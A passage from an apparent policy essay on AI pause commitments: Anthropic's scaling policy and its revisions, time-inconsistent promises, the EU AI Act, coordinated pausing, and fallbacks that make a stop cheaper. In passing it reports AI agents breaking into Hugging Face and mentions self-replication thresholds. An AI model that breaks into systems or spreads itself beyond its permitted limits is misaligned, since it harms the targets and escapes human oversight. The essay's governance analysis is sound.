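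Rivalry with China matters more to the argument against a full pause. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and the White House doesn't want to lose America's lead. But the rivalry is a weak reason for refusing a short delay. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. He also argued in September that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

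Government reluctance best explains why the second step stalled. Companies that fear competition law need official permission to agree on limits, but Trump offered them a voluntary accord instead. His reluctance can't explain why each company did so little by itself, since, as Altman said, there was no need to wait for legislation.

There is almost no direct evidence that users' dependence on AI was an obstacle to slowing down. ABC News listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's opposition, and did not mention hospitals or banks that couldn't manage without AI. Amodei cites AI's "great benefits" as a reason not to pause, but his examples are mostly in the future, such as cures for major diseases. His argument is closer to saying that stopping would sacrifice real value than to saying that people can no longer cope without AI.

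Users also had little reason to object, since no step threatened the AI they already had. The episode therefore provides little evidence of how they would respond to a rollback. Dependence may also have been an indirect obstacle, because customers' spending made Anthropic valuable enough to attract the investors who now want it to keep up.

A binding agreement among all the leading developers would help show whether competition or dependence is the main obstacle. If it is competition, companies that could verify one another's compliance should accept much longer delays. If it is dependence, an agreement would help much less, because customers would still want better models and governments would still want economic growth. Amodei's willingness to accept 60 to 90 days under a common rule is evidence that competition is the main obstacle, at least to a slowdown this mild.

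## Pause commitments made before dependence deepens

If pausing AI development will do more economic damage later, a government or company can decide now what would make it pause. A conditional pause commitment is a promise or rule, fixed in advance, that pairs a warning sign with a response. The warning sign might be a model passing a test of its ability to help make biological weapons, and the response might be halting training until safeguards are ready. People who disagree about how likely the danger is may still agree on what would count as evidence of it, and agreement is easier while a pause would do little economic damage.

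Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, calls these if-then commitments. His 2024 paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, quoted in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes them as promises to have certain safeguards ready once a model gains a certain ability. The developer delays its work if the safeguards would otherwise come too late, so a pause is the fallback rather than the main promise.

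### Why a sensible promise gets broken

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the basic difficulty in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time inconsistent if it is the best one when it is made but not when it is due to be carried out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. The government says it won't pay for dams there. But people know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the money, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

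A promise to pause AI development can fail in the same way. Suppose that in year one a government promises to halt training in year three if developers' safeguards aren't ready by then. If developers believe the promise, they spend 5 units on safeguards, and the chance that the safeguards won't be ready is 10 percent. If they don't believe it, they spend nothing, and the chance is 50 percent. By year three, a pause would do 60 units of harm, while continuing without safeguards would do an expected 40.

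| | Spent on safeguards | Chance they are not ready | Cost if they are not ready | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers believe the promise, and the government keeps it | 5 | 10% | 60 (pause) | 11 |
| Developers don't believe it, and the government doesn't pause | 0 | 50% | 40 (harm) | 20 |

In year one, the promise is worth making. But if the safeguards aren't ready in year three, breaking the promise saves 20 units. Developers can work this out in advance, so they don't prepare, and society ends up with the outcome in the second row.

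Dependence weakens the promise by raising the cost of the pause. If a pause cost only 30 units in year three, the government would want to go through with it, and developers would have good reason to believe the promise. Growing dependence can therefore do damage years before any warning, by making developers doubt that anyone will stop them. A penalty for breaking the promise would also make it believable if the government stood to lose more than 20 units, for example in lost trust.

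### Anthropic's pledge

The best-documented promise is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic (2023) adopted in September 2023. It drew on work by METR's predecessor and Paul Christiano, whose essay contained much of the closing-window argument. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, and said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than those safeguards. It also said it would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold, and it designed the tests to give a warning slightly before the model reached the dangerous level.

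Anthropic promised a frontier pause. If it found that a deployed model was more dangerous than it had thought, it would stop supplying new customers, but it expected to be able to keep serving existing ones in most cases. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The governance commitments in the July 2026 version don't include that financial promise, and by November Anthropic had agreed to about $900 billion in purchases and leases.

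The pledge always had exceptions, and they grew. The table follows the wording of Anthropic's policies and Williams and Freund's account in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| Period | When Anthropic would stop | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2023 | Its models had outgrown its safeguards | It might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a catastrophe |
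| From October 2024 | The same | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| From February 2026 | It had a clear lead, or all its close rivals had strong safeguards that it had not matched | In other cases it makes no promise, though it now says it would "strongly consider" a pause |

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 revision removed that language. It kept the safeguards already in place but turned many of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now also publishes reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

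The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). They apply only to models that pass its threshold for automating AI research, and only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals are all careful. They therefore don't cover the very likely situation in which one close rival is careful and another is careless.

### Why Anthropic changed it

The earlier policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, mainly filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It was not sure at the time that its model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed it to develop them and that the cost was reasonable.

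In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains why he pushed to revise Anthropic's policy. Its next levels appeared to require protecting models from theft by governments, and he saw no way to do that within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years. If Anthropic declared that a model had reached one of those levels, the policy could greatly damage the company while benefiting the public little. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments.

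Anthropic's conduct fits the example well, since it kept its promise when the response was manageable and revised it when the response might have been a long pause. But Karnofsky would call the earlier pledge a mistake rather than a good plan that became inconvenient. He never thought one company should stop while its rivals continued, and he says some of them would treat a pause as an opportunity. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point to TIME. Neither argument depends on customers who can't do without the next model, so this too is better evidence about competition than about dependence.

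Karnofsky's other reason is that a company can become unable to show that a model is safe long before it can show that the model is dangerous. More than nine months after activating the third level, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk in question was high. He thinks a company that paused alone during such a period would mostly be accused of raising a false alarm.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favorably because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still expect the revision to make the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. A pause by a leading developer would also have been a much stronger warning than a report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all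 such promises by AI companies worthless.

That seems too strong, given what the policy achieved in 2025. But the trigger's later history is a reason for caution. Anthropic revised the trigger, its threshold for automated AI research, in February, April and July 2026. Under the July wording, AI could make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress was not speeding up. This wording is defensible, because other factors might keep offsetting AI's contribution. Still, Anthropic was redefining its own threshold in the same month that, according to METR, its models may already have crossed it.

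### Other promises, and requests for the means to stop

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to say what level of risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is a promise to pause, but each company sets its own level and faces no penalty for breaking the promise. Williams and Freund report that 12 companies had published safety frameworks of this general kind by early 2026.

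OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the risk level it calls critical. Several outside experts thought the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that level, and OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI deactivated the model. Altman said the incident also forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a frontier developer can stop at short notice, but OpenAI seems to have stopped because of a frightening event rather than a threshold it had set in advance.

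In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the world create the option of a coordinated pause in AI development. Its essay *When AI builds itself* says that leading developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree in advance on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide, but the essay doesn't propose answers to these questions. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). The AI researcher Gary Marcus suspected that Anthropic was promoting an option it never meant to use, ahead of its share offering (Outlook Business, *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*).

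The AI employees' letter to the US government, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on July 28. The signers asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. Willison (2026) reports that the letter had 1,324 signatures by August 2. According to an early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers included almost 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, about 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

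The letter contains no trigger for a pause and no call to slow down now. Mowshowitz thinks this is why so many people could sign it. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that it understates the danger, and compared its authors to engineers who praise a bridge that many experts expect to collapse. Both are probably right. One company said in 2023 how it would respond to a warning. In 2026, more than a thousand employees across the industry said that nobody yet had the tools to coordinate such a response.

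### Making a promise hold

*Coordinated Pausing* is a 2023 proposal from the research group GovAI for rival developers to pause together. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the others are told and also pause related work. The proposal describes four versions, in which developers act voluntarily, sign an agreement, share one auditor, or obey a law. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities.

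An outside auditor mainly solves the problem of companies judging themselves. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only when a model is past the automated research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's own officers or governing bodies normally decide whether both conditions hold, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. Even a fully independent auditor can only report that a company has broken a promise, so something else has to penalize the company for breaking it.

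The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger tools. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If a provider offers safety commitments during talks about a serious risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these powers on August 2, 2026.

But the Commission has to choose to act, and it will face the same temptation in year three as the government in the example. A recall is a rollback, so this power becomes harder to use as more customers come to depend on the model. The Act gives the Commission no equally explicit power to halt a training run.

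The fines are also small compared with the cost of a pause. The maximum for providers of these models is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. In the earlier example with 20 percent quarterly growth, a year's frontier pause cost the company at least $23 billion. The threat of losing the European market is a much stronger incentive to comply.

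A law with automatic triggers would go further, because officials would have to act to prevent a pause instead of acting to start one. Japan's reactors stayed off for years under a similar default. The closest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. If so, it would require withdrawing existing systems as well as pausing frontier development.

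The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would not affect most current uses, so users would be less likely to resist it.

A national law still doesn't bind other countries. Barnett, the MIRI researcher, takes some encouragement from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Anthropic's essay cites the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but warns that such arrangements took decades to build and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control. States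 can also leave such treaties, as the United States did in 2019 when it withdrew from the intermediate-range missile treaty after accusing Russia of cheating.

### Keeping a stop cheap

The other approach is to make stopping less disruptive, so that a future government needs less willpower to do it. This doesn't require anyone to agree on what should trigger a pause, and it can help even if every promise to pause fails.

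Barnett recommends measures that he expects to impose little burden now. Governments would find out where AI chips are and require new ones to report their location through a mechanism that owners can't turn off. They would encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, which would keep the chips in a few large data centers. Export controls would keep chipmaking equipment in countries likely to cooperate with inspections. Developers would have to report their models' abilities and any incidents, perhaps to inspectors based inside the company, as in American nuclear plants. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their largest data centers are.

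He wants governments to start early because nobody knows in advance where the points of no return are, such as how many untracked chips would be too many. This is a good argument for cheap, easily reversed measures, but a weaker one for expensive measures, because the points of no return might also be very far away.

Barnett's measures mostly preserve governments' ability to halt training. They do little for a hospital whose staff have forgotten how to work without AI. One measure, having everyone rent AI from a few large data centers, would make training easier for governments to monitor, but it could leave the hospital worse off because more services would fail together if one of those centers shut down.

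The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business or harming its customers. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move the work to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan adequately. These rules would normally cover an AI service that a bank uses to process payments.

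Extending this requirement to hospitals and power companies would make it easier to withdraw one dangerous model. The Pentagon took more than seven months to replace Claude, partly because of approvals and disconnections it could have prepared for. To prepare for a general shutdown, a firm would need a fallback that uses no advanced AI, and its staff would need to practice using it. That costs much more, so it makes sense mainly for services where a long interruption would kill people or stop payments.

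These fallbacks would lower the cost of a rollback much more than the cost of a frontier pause. Developers could reduce the cost of a pause by signing shorter leases and keeping enough cash to survive a year without a new model. Anthropic promised something close to this in 2023. A regulator could require these preparations, much as bank regulators require banks to hold capital against losses, though developers would then have less to spend on growth.

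### Wrong triggers and rules that last too long

The most practical objection to an early commitment is that it may be tied to the wrong trigger. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could do half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself on the internet, each of which would take an expert 2 to 8 hours. In October 2024 the company decided that these abilities would call for more testing instead of the stronger safeguards. Today's agents work alone for days and would probably meet the original threshold. A law requiring a halt at that threshold might have stopped development over an ability that Anthropic no longer considered dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards.

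A false alarm like that will also make people slower to accept the next pause, and Karnofsky expects companies that face unreasonable rules to follow the wording while ignoring the purpose. A trigger can also fail to go off when it should. For example, a test for help with biological weapons would not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

If rivals aren't bound, a pause may let a less careful developer take the lead. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one company, but a weaker one to tests, reporting and fallbacks, which hardly slow anyone down. It also doesn't justify refusing a promise that takes effect only when rivals make the same one. Anthropic's June proposal is conditional in this way, but its main weakness is that it has no reliable way to check whether developers comply.

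Early safety rules can also become entrenched, because Pierson's point that formal institutions are hard to change applies equally to them. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold lawmakers chose with the models of 2023 in mind. Barnett cites estimates that algorithms become at least three times as efficient each year. At the low end, a model that once needed 10^25 operations would need about a ninth as many two years later. The Commission can update the threshold, but companies will have built their compliance departments around the old one, and those with models just below it will resist a lower one.

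A pause rule that is easy to correct is also easy to weaken when it starts to hurt. Collingridge would favor such a rule, but Kydland and Prescott would worry that nobody would believe it. A partial solution is to allow changes but keep developers from making them alone. For example, an independent regulator could review each trigger on a fixed date every year, and any change that loosened it could wait six months before taking effect. A developer about to reach a trigger would then have to pause before it could get the trigger loosened.
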